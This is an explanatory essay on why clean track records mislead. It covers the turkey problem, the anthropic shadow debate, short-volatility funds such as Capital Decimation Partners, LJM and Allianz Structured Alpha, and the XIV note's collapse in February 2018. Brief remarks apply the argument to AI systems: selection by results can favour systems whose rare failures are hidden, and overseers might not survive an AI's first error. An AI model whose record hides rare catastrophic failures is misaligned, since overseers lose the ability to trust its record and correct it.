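Taleb also warns that after 1,000 days an observer can truthfully say there is no evidence of a coming disaster, but people tend to remember this as evidence that there will be none. The warning is useful, but Taleb draws the contrast between the two too sharply. A clear medical scan is some evidence that a patient has no cancer, and it is strong evidence if the scan would almost certainly have detected it. The turkey's clean days are poor evidence because they would have looked the same whether or not the farmer planned to kill it.

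### Unequal stakes

Another reply does not require doubting the bird's forecast. A turkey that predicts food every day is right on 1,000 days out of 1,001. Its success rate is 99.9%, the same as its final confidence under Laplace's rule. That is excellent by the usual standards of forecasting, but the turkey is killed on the one day it is wrong.

Suppose the turkey could escape for good by giving up its meals. Staying another day brings one more meal and, by Laplace's rule, a 1-in-1,002 risk of death. The turkey should stay only if it values its life at less than about 1,000 meals. It can therefore have good reason to leave even if it accepts the rule and trusts the record.

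Taleb uses this difference to map where statistics is reliable. Some decisions, such as a bet on a football match, depend only on whether a statement is true. Others, such as an investment, also depend on the size of the outcome. A single extreme value can dominate the total for some quantities, such as wealth, but not for others, such as human weight. Statistical methods fail most seriously when the size of the outcome matters and a single extreme value can dominate. In such cases Taleb asks for evidence of safety rather than evidence of danger, just as nobody needs evidence that a gun is loaded before refusing to play Russian roulette.

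The burden of proof has to vary with the stakes, or no one would ever use a new medicine. The turkey makes a poor trade because it risks its life for a meal. A patient with a fatal illness may reasonably take a drug with a much worse record than the turkey's 1,000 clean days.

### Records that only survivors can read

Comparing one record with others works only if the comparison includes the failures. Leaving them out causes survivorship bias. If 1,000 firms each have a 10% chance of collapse every year, about 349 will be left after ten years. If the annual chance is 1%, about 904 will be left. The survivors have clean records in both cases, so an investor who sees only those records cannot tell the cases apart without knowing how many firms there were at the start.

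In *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom apply a similar idea to humanity. If a past catastrophe had made human life impossible, nobody would be here to discover it. They conclude that people who estimate the risk of such catastrophes from the historical record will underestimate it. The "anthropic shadow" is the range of past events hidden in this way.

Their simplest example is a catastrophe with a 50% chance of happening in a given period and a 10% chance that humans survive it. Imagine 1,000 such planets. The catastrophe happens on 500 of them, and people survive on 50 of those. Together with the 500 planets where nothing happened, that leaves 550 inhabited planets, of which 50, or 9.1%, have a catastrophe in their past. The true chance of 50% is 5.5 times as high. If nobody ever survived the catastrophe, no inhabited planet would have one in its past, however common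 such events were.

The effect should be strongest for dangers whose frequency scientists estimate mainly from evidence on Earth, such as huge volcanic eruptions and asteroid impacts. Evidence from elsewhere can reduce the effect. For example, astronomers can count exploding stars in other galaxies, where the explosions would not have killed the people counting them.

### The case against the anthropic shadow

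Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that the anthropic shadow does not bias estimates of catastrophic risk from the historical record. Rose (2024) discussed the paper in a forum post of the same title. One commenter, Trammell, compared surviving a catastrophe to having a dry day. Suppose the daily chance of rain is equally likely to be 50% or zero. After one dry day, the probability of the 50% hypothesis falls from 1/2 to 1/3. If the danger is instead an eruption that would kill everyone, surviving the first period lowers the probability of the dangerous hypothesis by the same amount.

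If we add 1,000 safe planets, where the catastrophe never happens, to the 1,000 dangerous ones, then 1,000 safe planets and 500 dangerous ones have a clean past. Someone who knows only that they live on one of these 1,500 planets should put the chance that it is dangerous at 1/3. That chance does not depend on how lethal the catastrophe is, because the 1,500 exclude every planet that suffered one, whether or not anyone survived.

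The first calculation produced a factor of 5.5 because it compared the chance that a catastrophe happens with the chance that survivors have one in their past. These are different quantities, and the difference misleads only someone who uses the second to estimate the first. As a comment in the forum discussion *Don’t Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* explains, the underlying risk affects our existence only by affecting whether the catastrophe happened. Once we know whether it happened, the fact that we exist adds nothing to our estimate of the risk.

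Ćirković and colleagues' own general formula points the same way. They consider N occasions for a disaster, a chance α of disaster on each, and a chance β that a disaster is lethal. The probability that an observer exists and sees k past disasters is proportional to

αᵏ(1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵏ × (1 − β)ᵏ.

The lethality β appears only in the last factor. If α and β are independent and every value of each starts out equally likely, as in their calculation, that factor has no effect on the estimate of α. With no past disasters, the estimated risk on the next occasion is again the 1/(N + 2) of Laplace's rule, whether disasters are lethal or harmless.

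Philosophers disagree about how people should reason from the fact that they exist. On one view, you should reason as if you were randomly chosen from all observers who actually exist. On another, you should also favour hypotheses under which more observers exist. Another commenter, Finnveden, tested both views with an example involving two planets and an annual risk of either 50% or 10%, each equally likely at first. After a year of survival, the probability of the higher risk falls from 50% to 38.5% on the first view and to 35.7% on the second. Keeping it at 50%, as a full anthropic shadow would require, depends on a principle that Trammell thinks nobody defends.

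The critics have the better argument about estimating risk from a known history, but a clean history is still not reassuring. Trammell notes that anyone who sets an event's probability equal to its past frequency will underestimate the probability of an event that has never happened, but this applies to ordinary events such as rain as well as to extinction.

The disagreement has practical consequences in physics. Hut and Rees argued in 1983 that particle accelerators were safe because natural cosmic rays had struck the Earth and Moon at higher energies for about 4.5 billion years without destroying them. Ćirković and colleagues reply that this survival is not evidence of safety, since nobody could have observed the alternative. By the critics' reasoning, it is evidence, because if such disasters destroyed a planet like the Earth once every billion years on average, its chance of lasting 4.5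 billion years would be only about 1%. Tegmark and Bostrom avoided the dispute by looking at when planets formed. If planet-destroying disasters were common, most observers should live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed relatively late. They inferred that such disasters destroy a planet like the Earth less than once every billion years on average.

### An observer who would outlive the failure

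Thomas's paper also considers an observer on Mars, who would survive a catastrophe that destroyed life on Earth. Finnveden agrees with Thomas that the Martian and a person on Earth are equally well placed to judge the risk. If both start with the same beliefs and see the same clean history, neither has reason to be more confident than the other.

The Earth's survival is informative if the Martian chose the planet in advance, because the Martian would have recorded the Earth's destruction if that had happened. But a Martian who visits only inhabited planets would miss any that had been destroyed, just as the investor who sees only surviving firms misses those that failed.

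The Martian can also record a failure, revise the estimate and take precautions elsewhere, much as NASA reduced the Space Shuttle's risk after its accidents had exposed the causes. People on Earth could not do this, and neither could overseers who might not survive an AI's error. Both groups have to use other evidence to find the cause before the first failure.

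## Funds that sell insurance against market crashes

A fund manager can deliberately produce a long run of good results by selling other investors protection against a market crash, usually in the form of put options. A put gives its buyer the right to sell an asset at a set price, called the strike price, until a set date. The buyer pays a premium, as a homeowner does for fire insurance, and the seller keeps it whatever happens. The seller owes nothing if the asset's price stays above the strike price, but must pay the difference if it falls below.

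On 20 March 1992 the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies, stood at 411.30. A put expiring in May with a strike price of 380 sold for $2. The index was still near 410 in mid-May, so anyone who sold the put kept the $2. If the index had fallen by 20%, to 329, the seller would have had to pay $51, more than 25 times the premium. Traders call this position short volatility, because it earns small, steady gains when markets are calm and loses heavily when they are turbulent.

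### Capital Decimation Partners

That put belonged to an imaginary hedge fund, a private investment fund with few limits on its strategy. Lo (2001), in *Risk Management for Hedge Funds*, named it Capital Decimation Partners and used real market prices to calculate how it would have performed from January 1992 to December 1999. The fund started with $10 million. Each month it sold puts on the S&P 500 with strike prices about 7% below the market and no more than three months to expiry. It sold as many as its capital allowed after meeting the exchange's deposit requirement and keeping a further reserve.

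| | Capital Decimation Partners | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Average monthly return | 3.7% | 1.4% |
| Standard deviation of monthly returns | 5.8% | 3.6% |
| Worst month | −18.3% | −8.9% |
| Losing months out of 96 | 6 | 36 |
| Sharpe ratio | 1.94 | 0.98 |
| Value of $1 after eight years | $27.21 | $3.67 |

The Sharpe ratio is an investment's average return above that of a safe asset, divided by the standard deviation of its returns. Investors use it to compare funds that take different amounts of risk. A rule that needed no skill or forecasts had a Sharpe ratio twice that of the stock market.

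The ratio was so high because standard deviation measures only how much past returns varied, and these eight years included nothing like October 1987, when the S&P 500 fell by about a fifth in a day. In March 1992 the fund had $12.4 million and had sold puts on 265,000 units of the index. A sudden fall of 20% would have left it owing $13.5 million, more than its capital.

The record included a near miss in August and September 1998, when Russia defaulted on its debt and the fund lost 31.5% while the index lost about 14%. The fund then gained 27.0% in October and 22.8% in November, and finished the year up 87.3%. An investor could easily have taken the recovery as proof that the strategy could survive crises, much as NASA officials were reassured when shuttles with eroded seals returned safely.

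More elaborate statistics have the same weakness. Many banks and funds use value at risk, an estimate of the loss a portfolio should exceed only rarely, such as 5% of the time. Lo calculates that it would take 475 years of data to estimate the probability of an event that happens in 5% of years with a standard error of one percentage point.

Spreading money over several such funds may not help either. In one of Lo's models, two funds are unrelated except in a crisis that occurs in one period out of 1,000. Their measured correlation is below 1%, so they appear to diversify each other, but it rises to about 91% during the crisis.

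### How to imitate a skilled manager

Lo's fund may have earned a reward for taking a risk that others wanted to avoid. But *The Hedge Fund Game* (Foster and Young, 2008) showed that a manager can appear skilled even if the market pays no such reward.

Suppose that a manager without skill wants to beat the market by r every year. The manager takes a bet that multiplies the fund by 1 + r with probability 1 − q and loses everything with probability q. The bet is fair if it leaves the fund's average value unchanged:

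(1 − q)(1 + r) + q × 0 = 1, so q = r/(1 + r).

For an excess return of 10%, q is 1/11, or 9.1%. A manager with $100 million in safe assets could set up this bet by charging $10 million for a promise to pay $110 million if an event with a 1-in-11 chance happens during the year. Ignoring interest, the fund ends the year with either $110 million or nothing.

A manager who fakes an annual excess return of r survives each year with probability 1/(1 + r), and n years with probability 1/(1 + r)ⁿ. A manager who fakes 10% a year survives five years with probability 1/1.1⁵, or about 62%.

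| Faked excess return | Chance of ruin each year | Chance of a clean record after 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.8% | 78% | 61% |
| 10% | 9.1% | 62% | 39% |
| 20% | 16.7% | 40% | 16% |

The zero-failure bound does little to help investors judge these funds. At 95% confidence, five clean years rule out only an annual chance of ruin above 45%, and ten clean years only a chance above 26%.

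A manager can fake a record of beating the market by holding an index fund and adding fair bets. The chance of success is one divided by the factor by which the fund outgrows the market. Capital Decimation Partners outgrew the S&P 500 by a factor of 7.4 in eight years, so a manager using this method would have had about a 13% chance of matching its record.

Because the bets are fair, investors break even on average before fees and lose money after them. If the manager takes 30% of the profits, the fee on a $10 million gain is $3 million. Given the chance of ruin, the imitator's expected fee in the first year is $2.7 million, almost as much as a manager who earned the 10% through skill would collect.

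### Why pay and selection attract hidden risk

Investors have tried to solve this problem by changing how they pay managers. Foster and Young, in *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers* (2010), found that unskilled managers could still collect a substantial share of the fees meant for skilled ones under several such schemes. The example of a faked 10% return helps show why:

- If investors postpone the bonus for five years, the imitator still has a 62% chance of collecting it.
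- A clawback, which makes a manager return past bonuses after a loss, can at worst reduce the manager's pay to zero.
- Penalties for failure would have to be very large. With a 1-in-11 chance of ruin, a penalty has to exceed ten times the annual fee before the bet stops being profitable on average, and few managers could pay that much.

According to Young and Foster, requiring managers to invest their own money in the fund does not fully solve the problem either. A manager's own stake is in the same fair bet, so its average value does not change, and the manager earns fees in addition.

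*Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers* concludes that no pay scheme can separate skilled from unskilled managers by their past returns alone. Postponed bonuses and clawbacks cannot prevent unskilled managers from passing as skilled unless investors can also see what the managers hold and how they trade.

A list of holdings may still be hard to interpret. Lo invented a second fund that traded 500 securities. It increased its position in one of them from 5,850 shares to 33,013 in a week when the price fell from $40.25 to $36.50, then sold most of the shares after the price recovered. These trades reproduced the results of selling a two-year put on ten million shares with a strike price of $25, but they look like ordinary bargain hunting.

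Choosing managers by their returns raises the share who risk losing everything. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 managers are skilled and reliably beat the market by 10% a year, 200 imitate them with fair bets, and 700 honestly match the market. After five years, investors keep only the managers who have beaten the market by 10% every year. That leaves all 100 skilled managers and about 124 imitators, so the imitators' share has risen from 20% to 55%. Each remaining imitator has a 9.1% chance of losing everything in the following year.

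The same arithmetic applies to any selection by results, including a choice among AI systems, even if no one is dishonest. A manager who believes in a strategy and doesn't see its crash risk passes the test as often as one who knows about the risk. *Rewarding Trading Skills without Inducing Gambling* notes that strategies with very rare, large losses seem especially well suited to making luck look like skill.

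Luck can also create an impressive record. Lo calculates that if 30 funds have no skill, the best will have a Sharpe ratio of 2.04 on average, slightly above that of Capital Decimation Partners. A merely lucky fund will probably do worse the next year, whereas a fund that sells crash insurance can keep up its performance until the crash.

A good record also attracts new money, which earns the manager more fees. Lim, Sensoy and Weisbach (2016), in *Indirect Incentives of Hedge Fund Managers*, estimate that for the average hedge fund, this indirect incentive is at least 1.4 times as strong as the direct incentive from performance fees and the manager's own stake. Reforming the fee contract therefore leaves managers with much of their incentive to produce a good record.

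### LJM Preservation and Growth

LJM, a Chicago firm, sold options on S&P 500 futures, mostly puts. In January 2013 it opened a mutual fund that let ordinary savers invest in the strategy. The LJM Preservation and Growth Fund's *Annual Report* (2017) shows a return of 12.0% a year over the three years to October 2017, against 10.8% for the S&P 500. The fund gained in every quarter of the last financial year. Its return since 2013 was weaker, at 5.3% a year against 14.9% for the index. SLCG Economic Consulting points out that the fund lost heavily when the market dropped in 2014 and 2015, so the record contained some warning.

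The annual report also listed the fund's options. On 31 October 2017 the fund had sold puts covering about $20.7 billion of the index, 27 times its net assets of $768 million, and had bought puts covering about $2.3 billion. The puts it had sold had a market value of only $15.5 million, because few traders expected a fall large enough to trigger them. Anyone who added up the list could have seen a risk that the returns did not show.

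Over two trading days, 2 and 5 February 2018, the S&P 500 fell by more than 6%, and the VIX, an index of the volatility implied by option prices, rose 177%. LJM's mutual and private funds lost more than $1 billion, about 80% of their value. The same turmoil destroyed XIV, an exchange-traded product based on a similar bet. *How LJM Preservation and Growth Failed Investors*, an article from the time, reports that the mutual fund's share price fell from $9.67 to $4.27 on 5 February and to $1.94 the next day.

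The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, sued LJM three years later. According to the SEC's *Complaint* (2021), LJM had told investors that the mutual fund's worst loss in a day would be about 20%, and that this figure came from testing the portfolio against past market shocks. In fact, the chief risk officer had doubled the fund's worst daily loss so far, about 9%, and rounded up, so the estimate was based on a record that did not include a worst-case loss.

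LJM ran the tests it described. Every trading day, its software calculated what the portfolio would lose in a repeat of eleven historical episodes. On nearly every day from late 2016 to early 2018, the tests showed possible losses greater than the worst case given to investors, and on many days the losses approached or exceeded 100%. LJM's owner, Anthony Caine, testified that he had never seen the reports. But in 2016, when investors asked about worst-case losses, he wrote in an email that the straight answers were "Real ugly. Hell I would run."

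LJM also advertised the strategy's strong performance in the 2008 crash. That was relevant evidence from a real crisis, but it applied only to the positions LJM held at the time. In late 2017, markets were calm and premiums were low, so the managers tried to maintain their returns by selling more puts, at strike prices closer to the market. One internal report estimated how much the mutual fund would lose if the index fell 5% and implied volatility rose by half. The estimate rose from 18.6% of the fund at the beginning of October to 61.4% on 31 January. Meanwhile, LJM promised in its newsletters to keep the level of risk consistent.

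In January 2018, the chief risk officer recommended reducing the risk. The SEC alleged that Caine refused because reducing it would have meant reporting a loss for the quarter. The record had helped LJM's assets grow from about $450 million to $1.3 billion in two years, and the fees of the firm that ran the mutual fund had risen by 400% between 2015 and 2017.

The SEC (2025) announced that the defendants settled in June 2025 without admitting or denying the allegations. Caine and his firms agreed to pay about $5.1 million, including interest and his penalty. According to the SEC, he had received more than $15 million from the firms in 2017 and 2018, including over $5 million after the crash.

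### Allianz Structured Alpha

The Structured Alpha funds belonged to the American asset management arm of Allianz, a large German insurer. Gregoire Tournant founded them in 2005 and sold them mainly to cautious institutions such as pension funds. Each fund's target was the return of a market index plus an additional 5% or 10% a year from options, depending on the fund. A manager who took fair bets to earn the additional return would have had a 48% chance of lasting 15 years with the 5% target and a 24% chance with the 10% target.

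The funds performed well until March 2020, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Allianz Global Investors U.S. LLC* (2023), and grew to more than $11 billion. Insurance Journal's *Architect of Allianz Fraud Made $60 Million as He Lied to Investors* (2022) quotes marketing material from February 2020 that called the funds "as prepared as ever" for a severe market disruption. When the pandemic hit markets weeks later, the funds lost more than $7 billion. Five lost 49% to 97% of their value in the first quarter, The Wealth Advisor reported.

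Besides looking at returns, these investors had asked for risk reports and lists of positions, which Foster and Young's argument implies they needed, but the managers had falsified them. The company pleaded guilty to fraud. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts*, Tournant and a colleague altered more than 75 risk reports that an independent Allianz unit had prepared. In one, they halved a projected crash loss of 30.82%. In another, the SEC (2022) found, they changed a loss of 42.15% to 4.15% by deleting a single digit.

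They also hid a near miss. On 24 August 2015, a day of market turmoil, one fund lost 18.26%. When an investor asked the following year for daily returns, Tournant changed the figure to 9.26% and reduced some of the gains on nearby days so the totals would still look right. The investor was therefore judging the fund by a record that hid about half the loss on its most informative day.

Allianz had told investors that the funds would protect themselves by buying puts with strike prices 10 to 25% below the market. From late 2015, the managers bought cheaper puts that would pay out only after a much larger fall, which left investors with less protection than they had been promised. From February 2018, the strike prices averaged 30 to 50% below the market. The U.S. Department of Justice alleged in its indictment of Tournant that he ordered enough of these puts for the funds to pass a stress test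 used by the company's risk department.

No one in the risk department was responsible for checking the strike prices. An internal audit in 2017 found outdated risk figures in the marketing material, but the auditors left the full review to specialists inside Tournant's group, whose pay depended on the funds' returns.

Many investors would consider the pay scheme strict. Allianz charged no fixed management fee, only 30% of returns above the index, and investors paid only once earlier losses had been recovered. The managers could still earn more by taking larger risks. Tournant received $13 million in 2019 and more than $60 million over the period of the fraud. After his conviction he forfeited $17.6 million, less than a third of that total, according to the SEC (2025). Recovering the rest would not have come close to covering the losses. A court also sentenced him to probation and 18 months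 of home incarceration.

### When selling crash insurance makes sense

Selling options can be a sound business, and neither case shows otherwise. Someone has to bear the risk of a crash, and people who would lose heavily in one may be willing to pay more for protection than it pays out on average. A seller who can afford the loss can then earn a real profit over time. Lo gives the example of reinsurers, which insure other insurers against catastrophes. They study the possible losses and their probabilities, and hold reserves to match.

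The size of this profit is hard to measure. In LJM's last full financial year, option prices implied an average volatility of 9.68, but actual volatility was 6.69, so buyers paid for more volatility than they got. But that was a calm year, so the gap may be just another peso problem.

A fair test has to include crashes. In Burnside and colleagues' data on the insured carry trade, which include the financial crisis, investors gave up about 1.4 percentage points of return a year for insurance. That was the sellers' profit before costs, and it is some evidence that selling insurance is profitable, though it is not statistically distinguishable from zero. A dollar invested with LJM in January 2013 had grown to about $1.28 by October 2017, but the 80% loss in its crash reduced that to about 26 cents.

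Whether such a strategy ruins an investor depends on how much of their money they keep in it. Suppose a strategy gains 3.7% a month, the average for Capital Decimation Partners, but loses everything in one month out of 120. Its average return is still 2.8% a month, yet an investor who keeps all their money in it will eventually be ruined. If an investor instead keeps 10% in the strategy and the rest in cash, rebalancing every month, they lose 10% of their money in the crash and still end the ten years about 40% richer.

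This calculation assumes that the investor can lose only what they put in. A seller of puts can owe more than that, but can limit the loss by also buying puts with a lower strike price. Lo's fund sold puts with a strike price of 380. If it had also bought the same number at 340, it could never have owed more than $40 per unit of the index, however far the market fell. At a tenth of its actual scale, the most it could have owed would have been about $1.1 million, less than 9% of its capital. The contracts set this limit, so it does not depend on any past record.

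The safer fund would have collected only $53,000 in premiums over the two months, or 0.4% of its capital, before paying for the protective puts. The fund Lo simulated collected ten times as much, so investors who compared the two on returns would have chosen the one that a crash could bankrupt.

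## The XIV note and its collapse on 5 February 2018

The XIV note lost 96% of its value on the day LJM's mutual fund lost more than half. XIV was also a short-volatility bet, but anyone with a brokerage account could buy it as easily as a share. For seven years it had beaten the stock market by a wide margin. When volatility jumped, XIV and similar products required trades that pushed volatility higher still. The more money people had invested in these products, the larger those trades were.

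### A note that gained in calm markets

The VIX measures how much traders expect the S&P 500 to move over the next 30 days. The Chicago Board Options Exchange calculates it from option prices. Traders can't buy the VIX itself, because it is a formula, but they can bet on it with VIX futures, which settle at the level of the VIX on a set date. Someone who sells a contract at 15 gains if the VIX is 12 on that date and loses if it is 30.

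VIX futures usually trade above the current level of the VIX. *Passive Funds Affect Prices* (Todorov, 2021) found that they did so 78% of the time. A contract's price has to match the VIX by the settlement date, so it tends to fall while markets stay calm, and the seller gains.

The Swiss bank Credit Suisse launched XIV in November 2010. It was an exchange-traded note, a debt of the issuing bank that investors can trade on a stock exchange. Before a small fee, its value changed each day by the same percentage as an index of the two nearest monthly VIX futures, but in the opposite direction. A 100% rise in the index in one day would make the notes worthless.

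### The record up to January 2018

XIV started at $10, adjusted for a later split. It reached $146 in January 2018 and was worth $108.37 on Friday 2 February, an average gain of about 39% a year since it started. In 2017 it returned 187.5%, against 22% for the S&P 500, according to Set Capital's *Consolidated Third Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), from a lawsuit by investors who lost money. The market was extraordinarily calm that year. Fortune (2018) reported that the average VIX for 2017 was lower than the VIX on any single trading day between December 1995 and June 2005.

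XIV had traded for about 1,800 days without a wipe-out. By the zero-failure bound, this record rules out only wipe-out rates above 0.17% a day, or about 34% a year. The gains also do not prove that investors were being rewarded for the risk. XIV had multiplied their money by 10.8, and by Foster and Young's reasoning, an unskilled manager making fair bets would have had about a 9% chance of doing the same.

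Even a record that includes the collapse can look good when it is summarized by its average daily return. Murray and Sammon calculate in *Measuring Longer-Horizon Leveraged ETF Performance* (2026) that XIV's average daily return from November 2011 to 15 February 2018 was 0.234%. Earning exactly that every day would have turned $1 into $40.25, but XIV turned $1 into $0.94. The average stayed high because a single loss of 96% lowers the average of almost 1,600 daily returns by only about 0.06 percentage points.

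XIV also grew in total value, from about $720 million in March 2014, according to figures in the bank's prospectus, Credit Suisse (2014), to $1.86 billion at the end of January 2018. Over the same period the number of notes investors held fell from 24.8 million to about 15 million. The growth came from the rising price of each note, so XIV would have grown even without new money.

Most of the money was therefore still in the note when it collapsed. Set Capital's figures imply that investors who cashed in their notes before the collapse gained about $364 million in total. Murray and Sammon estimate that investors lost about $1.77 billion in the first half of February 2018.

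### Why the funds had to buy

XIV promised the inverse of each day's move, so whoever hedged it had to adjust the futures position daily. Suppose that a fund with assets A has sold futures worth A, and that futures then rise by a fraction x. The futures it has sold are now worth A(1 + x), while its assets have shrunk to A(1 − x). To deliver the inverse of the next day's move, its position must equal its assets again, so it has to buy futures worth

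A(1 + x) − A(1 − x) = 2xA.

A fund that promises twice the daily move of VIX futures has to buy the same amount. It starts with futures worth 2A, which grow to 2A(1 + x), while its assets grow to A(1 + 2x). It now needs futures worth 2A(1 + 2x), so it must buy the difference, which is again 2xA. The table shows both funds after a 10% rise in futures.

| | Inverse fund | Twice-leveraged fund |
|---|---|---|
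| Assets before | $100 | $100 |
| Futures position before | −$100 | +$200 |
| Futures position after a 10% rise | −$110 | +$220 |
| Assets after | $90 | $120 |
| Position needed for the next day | −$90 | +$240 |
| Futures to buy | $20 | $20 |

In *Preying on Leveraged ETFs*, Zhao (2026) gives the general rule that a fund promising L times the daily move must trade A(L² − L)x, where A is its assets before the move and x is the move. Because L² − L equals 2 for both L = −1 and L = 2, an inverse fund must trade as much as a double-leveraged fund of the same size.

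The two kinds of fund bet on opposite outcomes, so their holdings can cancel out even though their purchases add up. Todorov gives the example of the VIX market in February 2018, when the funds' net share of the market was close to zero, which hid the danger from their rebalancing. The potential impact of that rebalancing was 133% of the size of the market in the two nearest contracts.

These purchases can themselves raise the price of futures, which obliges the funds to buy more. Let s be the rise that comes from outside causes, and suppose that for every 1% that futures rise, the funds' purchases add a further g%. The total rise x then satisfies

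x = s + gx, so x = s / (1 − g).

Zhao calls a measure of this kind the loop gain. It depends on how large the funds are relative to the market they trade in. If the funds double in size and the market stays the same, g doubles, but the total rise can increase by much more. The table starts from a rise of 34%, which is how much VIX futures had risen by 16:00 on the day XIV collapsed.

| Size of the funds | Loop gain g | Total rise in futures, and loss on an inverse note |
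|---|---|---|
| No funds | 0 | 34% |
| Small | 0.15 | 40% |
| Twice as large | 0.30 | 49% |
| Four times as large | 0.60 | 85% |

### The afternoon of 5 February

According to *The equity market turbulence of 5 February* (2018), published a month later by the Bank for International Settlements, the S&P 500 fell by about 4% that Monday, and the VIX rose by 20 points, its largest daily increase since the 1987 crash. The funds usually rebalanced just before 16:15, when they calculated their daily values. Other traders knew this, and some seem to have started bidding up VIX futures around 15:30 in anticipation. In one minute at 16:08, traders exchanged 115,862 contracts, about a quarter of the entire market.

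McCann, Meng and colleagues (2018) reconstructed XIV's collapse minute by minute in *Material Misrepresentations in XIV's Prospectus Led to $700 Million in Losses*. They work for a consultancy that specialises in investor lawsuits, but they based their estimates on recorded futures trades. The indicative value in the table is the value of a note calculated from futures prices. Credit Suisse had promised to publish this value every 15 seconds.

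| Time | Futures compared with Friday | Estimated indicative value | Published indicative value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friday's close | | $108.37 | $108.37 |
| 16:00 | +34% | $71.53 | $72.59 |
| 16:05 | +50% | $54.42 | $53.43 |
| 16:08 | +57% | $47.06 | $47.67 |
| 16:10 | +80% | $21.85 | $27.09 |
| 16:11 | +98% | $2.21 | $27.09 |
| 16:15 | +96% | $4.41 | $24.89 |
| 17:10 | +67% | $4.82 | $4.22 |

If the funds' purchases caused all of the increase from 34% to 96%, the loop gain was about 0.65. This figure is rough because other traders were also buying and some sellers had probably withdrawn.

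The number of contracts shows the feedback more directly. Each VIX futures contract covers $1,000 times the price, and investors held nearly 15 million notes. At 16:00, someone who had hedged all of those notes with futures needed to buy about 54,000 contracts to restore the balance. By 16:15, the rise in price had increased that number to about 105,000. This closely matches *Set Capital LLC v. Credit Suisse Group AG* (2021), a ruling by the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit, which says the bank bought more than 105,000 contracts in those 15 minutes. The court took its facts from the investors' complaint, as it had to at that stage of the case.

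The published value stopped following the futures shortly after 16:09. S&P Dow Jones Indices, which calculated the underlying index, used a feature called "Auto Hold" that repeated the previous value if the index moved too far. The SEC (2021) found that the company had never disclosed this feature and that its staff could have switched it off. The company paid a $9 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings.

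For almost an hour, investors could therefore believe that XIV was worth about $25 and had survived. McCann and colleagues estimate that people who bought after 16:15 paid $824 million, an average of $28.60 a note, which was about $700 million too much. The same error may have helped existing holders, because McCann and colleagues also estimate that the true indicative value reached zero at 16:10:56. Under the 2014 prospectus, an indicative value of zero at any moment made the notes permanently worthless.

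### Was the loss 84% or 96%?

Accounts of the collapse give different losses because XIV had both a market price and an indicative value. The indicative value fell from $108.37 to $4.22, or 96%. The market price depended on buyers, many of whom were relying on an indicative value that had stopped updating. BIS reports a fall of 84% without stating which value it used, though it was probably the market price in evening trading. The Associated Press' *Credit Suisse winding down Inverse VIX ETF* (2018) gives 91%.

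The market price was especially misleading at the 16:00 close of regular trading. It had fallen by only 14% that day, according to CMLviz's *The Astonishing Story Behind What Really Happened to XIV* (2018), while the indicative value had already fallen by a third. Holders who did not sell had a claim to the indicative value, so its 96% fall is the better measure of their loss.

### The 80% termination clause

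Credit Suisse had the right to terminate the notes if their indicative value fell to 20% or less of the previous day's closing value. On 5 February that threshold was $21.67, and the indicative value fell below it shortly before 16:10. The bank announced the termination the next day (Credit Suisse, 2018) and paid holders $5.99 a note on 21 February. An investor who bought at the $10 launch price and never sold lost 40% over seven years.

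The clause protected the bank. A note cannot be worth less than zero, but futures can rise by more than 100%, and the bank would have borne any loss beyond that point if its hedges had failed.

The clause does not seem to have made a temporary loss permanent. If the bank had not redeemed the notes, a note starting from its real value of $4.22 would have reached only about $5.24 by 6 March, less than holders received. Set Capital argues that the notes would have been worth about $30.88 by then. McCann and colleagues had published the same figure in 2018, but they started from the frozen value of $24.89.

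The daily reset had already made the loss permanent. If futures had fallen 49% the next day, back to Friday's price, XIV would have gained 49%, rising from $4.22 to $6.29. The note would still have been down 94%, even though the index was back where it started.

### Warnings outside the returns

Credit Suisse warned in the prospectus for XIV, its exchange-traded note (ETN), that "the long term expected value of your ETNs is zero." The bank added that the longer investors held the notes, the more likely they were to experience a fall that would allow it to terminate them. A product with a 5% chance of being wiped out each year has only a 36% chance of lasting 20 years.

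But the warning was less informative than it now seems. The bank applied it to all six notes in the document, including those that gained when volatility rose, and gave no probability or date. Strictly speaking, the bank also confused the average outcome with the typical one, since a small chance of an enormous gain can keep the average high while almost every investor loses. By January 2018 investors had seen years of very large gains despite the same warning, so they could easily dismiss it as legal boilerplate.

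The near misses contained more specific information. Set Capital describes three:

- In August 2011, XIV fell by about a third over three trading days, and its indicative value was down 38% at one point.
- On 24 August 2015, it fell 32% below its previous close in evening trading. The volume of futures traded that evening was nearly a third of the market in the two nearest contracts.
- On 24 June 2016, after Britain voted to leave the European Union, it fell 31%. About 118,000 contracts traded in the evening, nearly a quarter of that market.

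XIV recovered each time and went on to new highs. An investor who looked only at the size of the losses could conclude that XIV had passed three severe tests and had never come close to the 80% threshold. Even doubling the worst daily loss, as LJM did, would have given only about 64%.

The trading behind those losses supported the opposite conclusion. According to Set Capital, futures rose further each time than the jump in volatility justified, because the issuers of these products were all trying to buy at once. This was evidence that the feedback was already occurring, and it would grow stronger if the funds grew faster than the market.

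Credit Suisse responded to the near misses by announcing, one week after the June 2016 episode, that it might sell new notes only to buyers who agreed to sell it hedging instruments. This reduced the bank's exposure to a shortage of futures but did not protect people who already held XIV.

The mechanism was public knowledge by then. In August 2017, when XIV fell more than 13% in a day, *Vega volumes triple on Vix spike* reported that a Bank of America Merrill Lynch analyst had described "mechanical buying pressure" in VIX futures between 16:00 and 16:15. The next month, McMillan (2017) warned in *Will The Short Volatility Trade Ever Disappear?* that XIV and its main competitor could be wiped out in a day. In October, a blogger at the investing blog Early Retirement Now (2017) calculated that XIV had gained 1,079% since its launch, but still decided not to buy it.

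### Simulations of the 1987 crash

XIV had existed only since 2010, but shortly before the collapse ETF Trends published a test of how it would have done in October 1987. The test used the VXO, an older index similar to the VIX. The VXO rose from 36.37 to as high as 152.48 on 19 October 1987, a gain of 319%. One-month VIX futures had usually moved about half as much as the VIX, so they would have risen about 160%, more than enough to wipe out XIV.

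CMLviz, which sells trading tools, claimed after the collapse that earlier simulations going back to 1987 had shown no one-day fall of 80%, but it did not identify them. VIX futures did not exist until 2004, so anyone simulating 1987 has to assume how their prices would have behaved. Such simulations can differ widely because their results depend largely on that assumption.

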